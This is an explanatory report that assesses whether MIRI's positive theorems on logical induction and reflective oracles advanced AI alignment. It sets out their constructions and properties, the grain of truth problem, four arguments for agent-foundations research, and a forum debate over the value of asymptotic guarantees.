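# How to judge whether a positive theorem advanced AI alignment, with logical induction and reflective oracles as test cases

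## What logical induction and reflective oracles prove

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend. In the 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, approached it through agent foundations, the search for mathematical accounts of how agents reason and make decisions when they are part of the world they reason about. MIRI called part of this work highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Two theorems from HRAD, reflective oracles (2015) and logical induction (2016), are this report's test cases.

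Logical induction and reflective oracles are both positive results because they show that something researchers wanted exists or can exist in principle. It is less clear what to do with a positive result than with an impossibility proof. When Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt, people knew at once to stop looking for one. A proof that something exists leaves open what anyone should do with it.

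A positive theorem's value is harder to judge than its correctness. A competent reader can check the proof line by line, but the question about safe AI that the theorem was supposed to help answer usually exists only in prose. Two readers may accept the whole proof and still disagree about whether the theorem supplies what the question called for. According to Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, asked twelve reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers when it was weighing a grant to MIRI. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) faced the same difficulty in their own research, writing in *Logical Induction* that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". In place of a test, they collected seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists had asked of a good reasoner and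 looked at how many one construction could satisfy.

### Uncertainty about facts that logic has settled

Nobody has the computing power to work out the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people betting on it would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses this example to explain the work to other mathematicians, and points out that the bet is odd because the definition of pi already fixes the digit.

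Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not had time to work out. It differs from ordinary ignorance about the world. If you know a computer's program but have not seen its output, you may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss you missed. Or you may be unsure because the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and you have not done the calculation. Looking at the coin would resolve the first uncertainty, but only more thinking would resolve the second.

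Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second kind. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A provable statement follows from any statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument requires certainty that it isn't. Either way, the reasoner must already know the answer. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

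Yuan gives a second way to see this, using a theorem he credits to Haim Gaifman. An assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements is coherent if it obeys the usual rules of probability. A coherent assignment that accepts the axioms of arithmetic amounts to a probability distribution over models, the mathematical structures in which those axioms hold. A provable statement is true in every model, so it gets probability 1. Such an assignment can therefore represent uncertainty about statements that the axioms leave undecided, but not about a digit of pi, which the axioms determine.

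The usual defence of the probability rules is the Dutch book argument that anyone who breaks them will accept some set of bets that loses money however things turn out. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookie who knows the answer to a mathematical question can sell a guaranteed loss to anyone who doesn't. A reasoner with a finite computer cannot avoid every such loss. One repair, which Ian Hacking explored in 1967, is to relax the rules until someone has proved the implication in question. But this doesn't settle what probability to assign before the proof is found, which is the main problem.

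MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced logical induction on 12 September of that year, says the result arose directly from a narrower puzzle. MIRI had formalised two requirements for a reasoner under logical uncertainty. The reasoner should recognise patterns in what is provable, such as that a program cannot output both 3 and 4, and statistical patterns, such as that the digits of pi look evenly spread. Simple algorithms could meet either requirement, but to the researchers' surprise, the algorithms for one seemed incompatible with those for the other. Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to meet both.

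The same announcement presents the connection to safe AI as a hope. MIRI expected the framework to open up questions in decision theory and self-reference, and was "cautiously optimistic" about other problems in aligning AI with human values. For example, suppose an AI system learns what a person wants by watching them play chess. If the person makes a losing move, the system should not conclude that they wanted to lose. To avoid that conclusion, it needs a model of a player who knows the rules but has not worked out all their consequences.

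### The criterion

Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI kept the idea behind the Dutch book argument but weakened the bookie. They treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market.

Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a program called a deductive process outputs a growing list of proved statements. In the standard example, it releases on day n every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner aims to get the prices right before the proofs arrive.

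Traders bet against the reasoner. A trader is a program that produces, for each day n, a strategy for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell at the day's prices. The program must write out its strategy in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, the usual formal definition of "efficiently". The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices, so a strategy may buy less and less as a price approaches 50 cents, but it may not switch abruptly from buying to selling there.

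A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence on some day t, the trader could lose everything it has paid, which is at most 50t cents. From then on, every share it holds is worth a dollar, so each new share adds 50 cents of profit and the total grows without limit.

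The exact definition of exploitation requires a way to value a trader's holdings while most sentences remain unproved. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects the connectives "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the deductive process has proved by day n. Each such assignment gives a value for the trader's cash and shares on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

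Under the definition, a trader can also profit from inconsistent prices, without an opinion on which sentences are true. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two sentences is true but proves neither alone, and each share pays a dollar if its sentence is true. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents, spending five dollars. Once the proof that at least one is true appears, the shares are worth at least ten dollars under every truth assignment consistent with what has been proved, so the trader has gained at least five dollars.

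This criterion is more lenient than the old Dutch book condition because it rules out only exploitation by efficient traders whose winnings can grow without limit. A market that loses a finite amount to a clever trader and then corrects itself still satisfies it. The criterion's guarantees are therefore asymptotic, meaning that they concern the market's eventual behaviour and may not constrain it at any particular finite time.

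### How the algorithm finds its prices

The main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion. The proof constructs one and has to overcome a circularity, since the prices must leave the traders no profit but the traders' trades depend on the prices.

A sentence about the market itself shows why the continuity restriction is needed. Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share pays a dollar, so traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, χ is false and they should sell. A trader that switches from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would trade at every price. The continuity restriction rules this out, because a strategy that changes continuously from buying to selling as the price rises must pass through a price at which it does neither.

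For one trader and many sentences the argument runs through Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves some point where it was. Take the cube of all possible prices for the sentences the trader deals in that day. Define an adjustment that moves each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

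new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares bought))

Selling counts as buying a negative number of shares. A trader that buys 0.5 − p shares at price p pushes the price to 0.5, where it buys none. A trader that always buys one share pushes the price to 1, where it pays a dollar for something that can never be worth more. At a fixed point, where the adjustment changes no price, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it cannot profit whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in every case, so its total gain never reaches a dollar.

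The last step is to defeat all efficient traders together. A program can list them all by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting a program off when its time runs out. On day n, the algorithm takes the first n traders on the list. It runs each one under every possible budget of b dollars, scaling down trades that could lose more than b. It then adds the trades of all these copies into one combined trader, giving the copy of trader number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). Oscar Cunningham, replying to Yuan's post, called this combined trader a "super-bookie".

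Suppose an efficient trader exploits the market. Its possible losses are limited, so at least one of its budgeted copies is never restricted by its budget, and that copy exploits the market too. The combined trader holds a fixed fraction of that copy's position, and all the other copies, scaled down by their weights, can lose at most two dollars in total. The combined trader would therefore also make unlimited profits. But the algorithm sets each day's prices at an approximate fixed point for the combined trader, which keeps that trader's profits below a dollar. Hence no efficient trader exploits the market. The combined trader is not efficient, and the search for prices is too slow to be practical, but each day's prices take only a finite computation.

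### What follows from the criterion

The proofs of the further properties mostly share one pattern: if the property failed, a trader could make a business out of the failure.

Convergence is the simplest case. If a sentence's price kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60. It would earn at least 20 cents each round and never hold more than one share. So every price converges. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent in the traditional sense, with a price of $1 for every provable sentence and $0 for every refutable one.

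A program that enumerates proofs could also eventually assign 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every disprovable one, so the more important result is that a logical inductor can learn to trust sentences before they are proved. By the provability induction theorem, if an efficient program can write out a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, however long its proof. Consider a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but verifying it for large n may take impractically long. A market that kept pricing such sentences below 90 cents would lose money to a trader who repeatedly bought one, waited for its proof and collected the dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process with G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas kept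 turning out to be right.

A theorem about pseudorandom sequences addresses the digits of pi. Suppose that a fraction p of the sentences in an efficiently written sequence are true, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market prices, can select a subsequence with a different fraction. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. If far-out digits of pi are as hard to predict as they look, the sentence "this digit is a 7" gets a price close to 10 cents before a proof can feasibly be found. Yuan's reader would make the same bet, but the theorem covers an infinite sequence of ever more distant digits and doesn't fix a price for the 10^100th digit in particular. Together with provability induction, this theorem gives Garrabrant the two abilities that had seemed incompatible.

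The last group of properties concerns the market's prices for sentences about its own prices. Take a sequence whose nth sentence is "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents". The prices converge to 80 cents, staying so close that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. A related theorem, called self-trust, is roughly that today's probability for a sentence, given that its probability will later exceed 95%, is at least 95%. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out strong forms of such trust for systems that use only proofs. The probabilistic version avoids this obstacle through the same continuity that solved the problem χ posed for the market.

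Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have only two of the seventeen properties on their list: a program can compute it, and no efficient bookie can beat it. Ten more turned out to follow. They offer this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about mathematics, much as the axioms of probability gain support because they follow from a single ban on Dutch books. The evidence is respectable, because a criterion designed for one property rarely yields ten others. But it is little evidence that the algorithm is useful, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "ultimately impractical". A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), again presents the work as a partial solution, this time using philosophers' name for the problem.

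### Programs that predict each other

Work on reflective oracles came a year earlier and starts from game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code, so each can seemingly work out what the other will do.

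Suppose two deterministic programs each play heads or tails after predicting the other's choice, and the first wants to match while the second wants to differ. They cannot both succeed. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails, but then the first predicts tails and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Simulation doesn't help, because two programs that each run the other never finish. The contradiction is a form of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). If programs could always predict each other's output, someone could write a program that predicts its own output and returns the opposite.

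Giving programs access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, does not remove the difficulty. A program with this access can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs with access to the same oracle, and the opponent now has access too.

Classical game theory avoids the paradox by letting players randomise. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half, and neither can do better against the other. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. But to do this, the theory has to treat players as special objects, listed in the description of the game. In the real world, as Fallenstein and colleagues put it, players are no more special than "rocks or clouds". They set out to give game theory a foundation in which an agent's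 environment simply includes other agents. This goal clearly suits MIRI's programme, which is interested in agents that belong to the world they reason about.

Their solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query to it consists of a program T, which may flip coins and may consult the oracle itself, an input x, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The question is whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. In the general form that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use, an oracle O is reflective if for every query:

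- when T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, O answers 1 with certainty;
- when T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers 0 with certainty.

Both probabilities refer to T as it runs with O, so O's answers must be consistent with their own effects on T. If T always outputs 0 or 1, the conditions allow O to give either answer, or to randomize with any bias, only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p. If T sometimes runs forever without an output, O has more freedom, because it may count the missing probability toward either output. The 2015 paper considers only programs that halt with probability 1.

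The liar program M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q.

Suppose q is below one half. Then M outputs 1 with probability above one half, so by the first condition the oracle must always answer 1. That makes q equal to 1, a contradiction. Suppose instead that q is above one half. Then M outputs 0 more than half the time, so by the second condition the oracle must always answer 0. That makes q equal to 0, again a contradiction. The only remaining value is q = ½. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and the oracle can answer at random with even odds. Every reflective oracle must answer this query that way.

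Satisfying the conditions for one program is easy. The theorem is that a single oracle can satisfy them for all queries at once, even though the programs in those queries may consult the oracle about each other in any pattern. For suitable finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof that treats the queries as players in a game. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives consistent probabilities for the oracle's answers.

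Building an agent from the oracle takes one more device. Let the agent have two actions, 0 and 1, and a measure of how good each outcome is, a utility between 0 and 1. Write a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

and let the agent do whatever the oracle answers to the question whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. If the actions are equally good the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may randomise.

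The environment in this calculation may contain other agents of the same design. Each agent makes a single query instead of simulating the others, which avoids an infinite loop. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. In Matching Pennies, the coin tosses come from the oracle. A drawback of the second result is that when a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play, and their reasoning has no part in the choice.

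### The grain of truth problem

The 2015 agents know the game and one another's programs, whereas real players have to learn how others behave. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about players who learn by repeating a game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and always chooses the best action given what it has seen. If every player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (a "grain of truth"), play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

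The condition is very hard to meet. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and the other players' beliefs must give that strategy a nonzero probability. So the class of strategies that players consider possible must also contain the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is to cooperate until the other player's defection seems too close, then defect, which is also a strategy in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the best response may fall outside it.

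Before 2016 researchers knew only small classes of this sort. Work by John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, had shown that a class with a grain of truth cannot have certain attractive properties together. In 2009 Marcus Hutter included finding a large class in his list of open problems about idealised intelligence. His theoretical agent, AIXI, illustrates the difficulty. It considers every computable environment, weighted by simplicity, and picks the best action. But AIXI is not itself computable, so it does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

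Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem by replacing "computable" with "computable with access to a reflective oracle". Their class contains every environment that a coin-flipping program with access to one fixed oracle O can simulate. If a program may fail to produce an output, O supplies the missing probability in the same way for every query.

An AIXI-like agent predicts with a weighted average of all the environments in its class. No program can compute AIXI's average, so it lies outside AIXI's class. With access to the reflective oracle O, a program can compute the agent's average, so the average is itself one of the environments in the class.

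The other step shows that a program with access to O can also act optimally in any environment of the class. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had stated this in 2015 without a proof. The argument reuses the device from 2015. A program outputs 1 with a probability above one half exactly when the first of two actions has the higher long-run value, and the agent asks O whether the probability is above or below one half. Together, the two steps show that the agent that acts best on its beliefs about the class is itself a program with access to O, so an environment that contains such agents belongs to the class they all consider. Each agent gives some positive probability to the others and to every computable strategy.

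Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, provided the players know which game they are playing. If they don't, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The second player loses two rounds in three and could easily do better. But its initial beliefs put a high probability on permanent disaster if it ever plays tails, so it never tries tails and never gathers the evidence that would correct those beliefs. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent using it picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Such agents explore enough for their play to approach a Nash equilibrium even in an unknown environment.

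These results all require a reflective oracle, and the 2015 existence proof used the axiom of choice and gave no way of finding one. The 2016 paper shows that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate it by giving answers that eventually settle, though there is no way to know when they have. The program searches tables of answers to the first k queries, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It tests each table by running the programs in the queries for k steps and checking that neither condition has yet been violated. If a table passes, the program tries to extend it to k + 1 queries, and if no extension passes, it backtracks. There are only finitely many tables at each stage, and because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of extensions never ends. Each entry therefore changes only finitely often, and the final values form a reflective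 oracle.

Because some of their answers are random, reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem, even though each answer is a definite verdict about what a program outputs. If a program with access to any reflective oracle could decide halting, it could use that ability on the limit computable oracle to calculate the oracle's answers instead of asking for them. The liar program could then calculate the answer to the query about itself and do the opposite without any randomness, which is impossible with a reflective oracle, by the argument above.

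The agents' strategies are limit computable, which means that ordinary programs can approximate them. Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that practical methods might follow from a solution they call "purely theoretical". A logical inductor is more concrete, since a program computes each day's prices exactly. The limits of those prices, however, are only limit computable, like the oracle's answers. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within a given distance of one dollar.

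## Comparing the proof with the problem it was meant to help

The first step in judging a positive theorem is to write down the motivating problem as it stood before the proof. The next is to mark which parts of the problem the theorem solves, which it solves only in a weaker form, and which it leaves out. Writing the problem down first matters because, once a proof exists, it is tempting to describe the problem as whatever the proof solves.

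People disagreed about what problem HRAD was meant to help with. A reviewer who assessed a MIRI paper for Open Philanthropy thought MIRI believed that robust reasoning would resemble logical reasoning, and that obstacles to finding proofs would therefore also be obstacles for practical systems. MIRI replied that this did not quite capture its view.

### Four arguments for the research

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed papers and forum discussions, consulted people who had taken a position on HRAD, and found four arguments for it. Each argument implies a different test of whether a theorem succeeded.

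The most modest argument, incidental utility, is that the research improves understanding of some topics relevant to AI safety. For example, Wei Dai has argued that decision theory helps people see how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail. By this standard, a theorem succeeds if people learn anything relevant to safety from it, even if they would have learned more from other research.

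The deconfusion argument is more ambitious. "Deconfusion" is MIRI's word for learning to reason coherently about a concept that used to confuse people, as mathematicians eventually did with infinity. People who make this argument think nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about what agents are, much as nobody could have planned a flight to the Moon without calculus. They don't require the research to produce an exact theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in 2016 that he expected most of the benefit to come from posing problems crisply and from the simple core of a solution, and that the complicated parts would not carry over to real AI systems. By this standard, a theorem helps if it lets researchers think clearly about something they previously couldn't, even if its algorithm is unusable.

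The other two arguments require an exact theory. The precise specification argument requires one that lets someone build an AI system from the ground up and understand how it reasons, so a theorem should supply something to build with. The prediction argument requires one that lets someone take any AI system, including one produced by opaque machine learning, and foresee roughly how it will act. Rice and Manheim compare the difference to that between "there exists" and "for all" in logic. They found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, though some critics had attributed it to MIRI. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, had made it.

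A theorem can therefore pass one test and fail another. A proof that an uncomputable agent avoids some paradox might resolve a confusion but give engineers nothing to build. Engineers might also use a theory to build one well-understood system without it helping them understand a competitor's neural network.

The objections differ in the same way. Rohin Shah objects to deconfusion, arguing that an inexact theory is too many steps removed from a real system to help align it. Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey object to exact theories. Christiano suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy, and Dewey points out that AIXI is exact but does not seem to have been applicable to real systems. A new positive theorem is some evidence against Christiano's suspicion, because it shows that at least one part of reasoning has a clean theory. It does little to answer Dewey, who is concerned with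 whether such a theory can be applied once it exists.

### Logical induction

The closest thing to a prior statement of the problem is a list of seventeen properties that Garrabrant and colleagues collected. They published the list with the theorem, so they could have chosen properties that made the theorem look good. But most of the properties come from work that is decades older, and their algorithm lacks or may lack five of the seventeen. The table groups the main properties.

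| What people had asked for | What the theorem gives |
|---|---|
| A program can compute the probabilities | Proved |
| Beliefs obey the probability rules after unlimited thinking | Proved |
| Beliefs respect logical and statistical patterns before proofs arrive | Proved for the long run, with no date |
| The reasoner knows its own beliefs and trusts its later ones | Proved for the long run, with no date |
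| Belief in a true general law approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances | Impossible together with the first two |
| The algorithm is efficient enough to use | Not achieved |
| The reasoner can concentrate on questions that matter for a decision | Not achieved |
| The reasoner gives sensible answers about impossible situations | Unclear |
| Old evidence can support a newly invented theory | Unclear |

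The impossible item does not reflect a flaw in the algorithm. Consider a program that runs forever, although the axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove that it does. "The program has not halted after n steps" is true for every n, yet the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the program halts" does not approach zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker result. For any time limit that a computable function can set, the probability that the program halts within that limit approaches zero.

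The two failures are more serious for anyone who wants to build an agent, because an agent with limited time constantly has to choose what to reason about. The algorithm uses its time inefficiently, and users can't choose which questions it works on. For example, a user who cares about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't direct the market's computation to sentences relevant to it.

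The question about impossible situations also concerns decisions. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem was proved, classical logic allowed anything to follow from its falsehood, including 1 = 2. An agent that is a deterministic program faces the same difficulty when it compares three actions, because it will take only one of them, and the statement that it outputs one of the others is mathematically false. A logical inductor can assign some probability to such statements until the deductive process refutes them. Garrabrant and colleagues see intuitive reasons to expect its answers about what would follow from them to be reasonable during that time, but they have not proved this.

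The problem of old evidence comes from the history of science. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and the explanation counted strongly in the theory's favour. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has considered every hypothesis from the start, so no theory can later gain support from evidence the reasoner already had. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in data it has already seen. But it "invents" theories by running through every efficient method of detecting patterns, which does little to explain how a scientist comes up with a good theory.

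The gap is larger between the proof and the wider hope of helping to make AI safe. For MIRI's example of the losing chess player, logical induction supplies a general model of a reasoner who knows the rules but not all their consequences, but it gives no method for inferring from the moves what a particular player wants.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights all computable hypotheses by simplicity. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but practical machine learning methods often use its basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. They hoped logical induction would inspire practical methods in the same way, and that engineers would find it easier to make a system reliable if they could relate it to an ideal algorithm with known properties.

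Logical induction does well on the deconfusion test because researchers now know that one reasoner can meet two sensible requirements that had seemed to conflict. It falls short on precise specification because a builder would still need an efficient algorithm and a way to make decisions.

Logical induction also fails the prediction test, because no finite record of a system's probabilities can show whether the system meets the logical induction criterion. The criterion applies to any sequence of probabilities, whatever produced it, but changing the probabilities on finitely many days never affects whether the sequence meets the criterion.

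### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth problem is part of the problem that motivated reflective oracles, and outsiders had stated it precisely years before the theorem. It came out of Kalai and Lehrer's work, and Hutter listed it as open in 2009. Leike and colleagues solved it with a class that contains every computable strategy. Because the question was already mathematical, readers can mark this part as proved without arguing over what would count as an answer.

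Bayesian players with a grain of truth learn to play well if they know which game they are in, but in an unknown environment they may play badly forever. Leike and colleagues fix this by having the players use Thompson sampling instead. For any positive margin, the probability that each player is within that margin of its best response then tends to 1, which amounts to an approximate Nash equilibrium in the long run. But Kalai and Lehrer's problem was about players who always choose the best action given their beliefs. Thompson samplers sometimes do not, so the result for unknown environments addresses a slightly different problem.

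The theorem places no limit on computation. A later proof showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable, but a real machine still could not run the agents, because nobody can tell when an approximated answer has stopped changing. The agents must also consult the same oracle, which determines which equilibrium they play when there are several. Two AI systems from rival companies would have no shared oracle to coordinate them.

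Reflective oracles therefore do well on deconfusion. Two agents that can each predict the other seem to create a contradiction, and Fallenstein and colleagues showed how randomness removes it. For precise specification, they and Leike and colleagues define agents completely, but nobody can build the oracle those agents need. For prediction, they prove that agents of a particular design reach equilibrium, but this doesn't show how a system with a different design would behave.

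It is easier to say that a theorem solved something when the problem had already been stated exactly, but that doesn't strengthen the theorem's connection to safe AI. Kalai and Lehrer were asking about the foundations of game theory, so a complete answer to their question could still be a small part of what someone worried about interacting AI systems needs to know.

### The dispute over asymptotic guarantees

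Several entries in the table for logical induction are "proved for the long run, with no date", and readers disagreed over how much such proofs are worth. The fullest exchange is in a forum thread, *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. Tarn Fletcher opened it by linking to a blog post on behalf of the post's author, a critic who gave his name as Rob.

Rob accepted the proofs but objected to their definition of exploitation. The definition depends only on whether a trader can make unlimited profit, regardless of how quickly the market closes off an opportunity. He therefore thought the claim that an algorithm is a logical inductor gives no information about its behavior at any finite time.

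He put this in terms of the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence. Suppose the market learns pattern number k on day k million. Then it learns every pattern eventually, which is pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would require a day by which it has learned them all, but on any given day infinitely many patterns remain unlearned. The algorithm adds traders one at a time, so by day n only the first n traders on the list could have affected its prices.

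Rob illustrated a useless guarantee with two methods for finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method follows the function's slope and usually gets close quickly. The other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both converge, but the second is "just trolling you by satisfying your technical criteria". He also imagined altering the logical induction algorithm to stop adding traders after some unimaginably large number. This would ruin the guarantees but wouldn't affect any price within anyone's lifetime. He concluded that the guarantees could not be what would make such an algorithm useful.

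A participant called Alex made a related point about computability. Finding an algorithm whose running time grows like n¹² is encouraging, because people often improve such algorithms until they are practical. An exponential-time algorithm for a problem that has no polynomial-time solution is much less encouraging. Alex thought logical induction was in an even worse position, because no computable function bounds how long it must run before its probabilities are close to their final values.

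Garrabrant and colleagues had proved a version of this themselves, and the argument is short. Suppose a computable function did give, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of a dollar. Take any sentence and run two searches side by side:

- Look for a proof of the sentence.
- Look for a day, later than the function's deadline for some margin, on which the price is still further than that margin from a dollar.

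If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If the sentence is not provable, its price settles below a dollar, so the second search succeeds. Together the searches would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. So no such function exists for this algorithm or any other logical inductor, and making each day's calculation faster would not help.

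Vanessa Kosoy, who had written a paper applying a similar construction to forecasting, replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results. She took the theorem as an existence proof that certain long-run properties are achievable. A standard theorem in learning theory shows that choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the training data works in the long run if the class of rules is not too rich. Finding that rule is computationally intractable for neural networks, but gradient descent, which improves the network in small steps, works well in practice. She thought that efficient algorithms similar to logical induction might likewise exist for some large class of problems, though nobody knew what they were.

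Kosoy also argued that a uniform guarantee is too much to ask. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a billion days and then diverge, no reasoner can tell them apart before then. Ordinary Bayesian learning is also slow when the true hypothesis starts with a low probability. She said the market's guarantee would still hold against every trader on Rob's shortened list. Rob answered that the theorems cover infinitely many patterns and that a finite list would preserve only finitely many of them.

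Another participant, who used logical induction in their own research, gave a separate reason why uniformity is impossible. Imagine a thousand mutually exclusive statements, exactly one of which is true, with nothing to distinguish them before the proof arrives. A sensible market prices each at about a tenth of a cent. Some efficient trader has the true one written into its program and multiplies its money by a thousand. Harder facts of this kind always remain, so no day exists after which every trader's gains are small. The market made no error, since no reasonable bettor would have done better.

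The comparison with learning theory answers the general charge that asymptotic theorems are worthless. It is less effective against Alex's objection, because the theorem Kosoy cites comes with a computable estimate of how much data is enough for a given accuracy, and there is no comparable estimate for the probability that a logical inductor assigns to an arbitrary mathematical sentence.

### Counting mistakes instead of dating them

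Kosoy and the other participant also offered a finite guarantee. Learning theorists often prove a limit on how many mistakes a method makes without saying when it makes them. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state such a guarantee for the logical induction algorithm, but one follows from the amounts of money in their proof.

In the combined trader, the copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), so it contributes b × 2^(−k−b) dollars to the starting money. These contributions add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. The market sets its prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1 in total, so all the copies together always hold less than $3. No copy can lose more than its budget, so none holds a negative amount, and therefore no single copy can hold $3 or more.

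Take trader number 8 with a budget of $1. Its weight is 2⁻⁹, so it starts with 1/512 of a dollar, which is 1/1024 of the $2. Its money can therefore grow by a factor of less than

3 ÷ (1/512) = 1,536.

Suppose this trader can write out a sequence of provable sentences. Whenever the market prices one at 50 cents or less, the trader spends nearly all its money on it, waits for the proof and collects a dollar a share. Each round roughly doubles its money. Ten doublings multiply the money by 1,024, and an eleventh would multiply it by 2,048, which is over the limit. So the trader can complete at most ten rounds, however long the market runs. Milder errors allow more rounds, at most 32 if the price is 80 cents each time and at most 69 if it is 90 cents.

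This partly answers Rob's complaint, because the bound contains actual numbers. But it doesn't specify when the rounds happen. All ten might fall within the first hundred days, or the tenth might come after a trillion years, and someone who had seen nine couldn't tell whether another would come. The bound is therefore consistent with Alex's point that no computable function can determine when to trust the probabilities.

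It also doesn't count every wrong price. The trader's money is tied up while it waits for a proof, and the market may misprice thousands of other sentences in the same sequence before the proof appears. In each of the ten rounds, the market is wrong, the proof arrives and the trader can bet again. If proofs are slow, the market can make many errors within those ten rounds.

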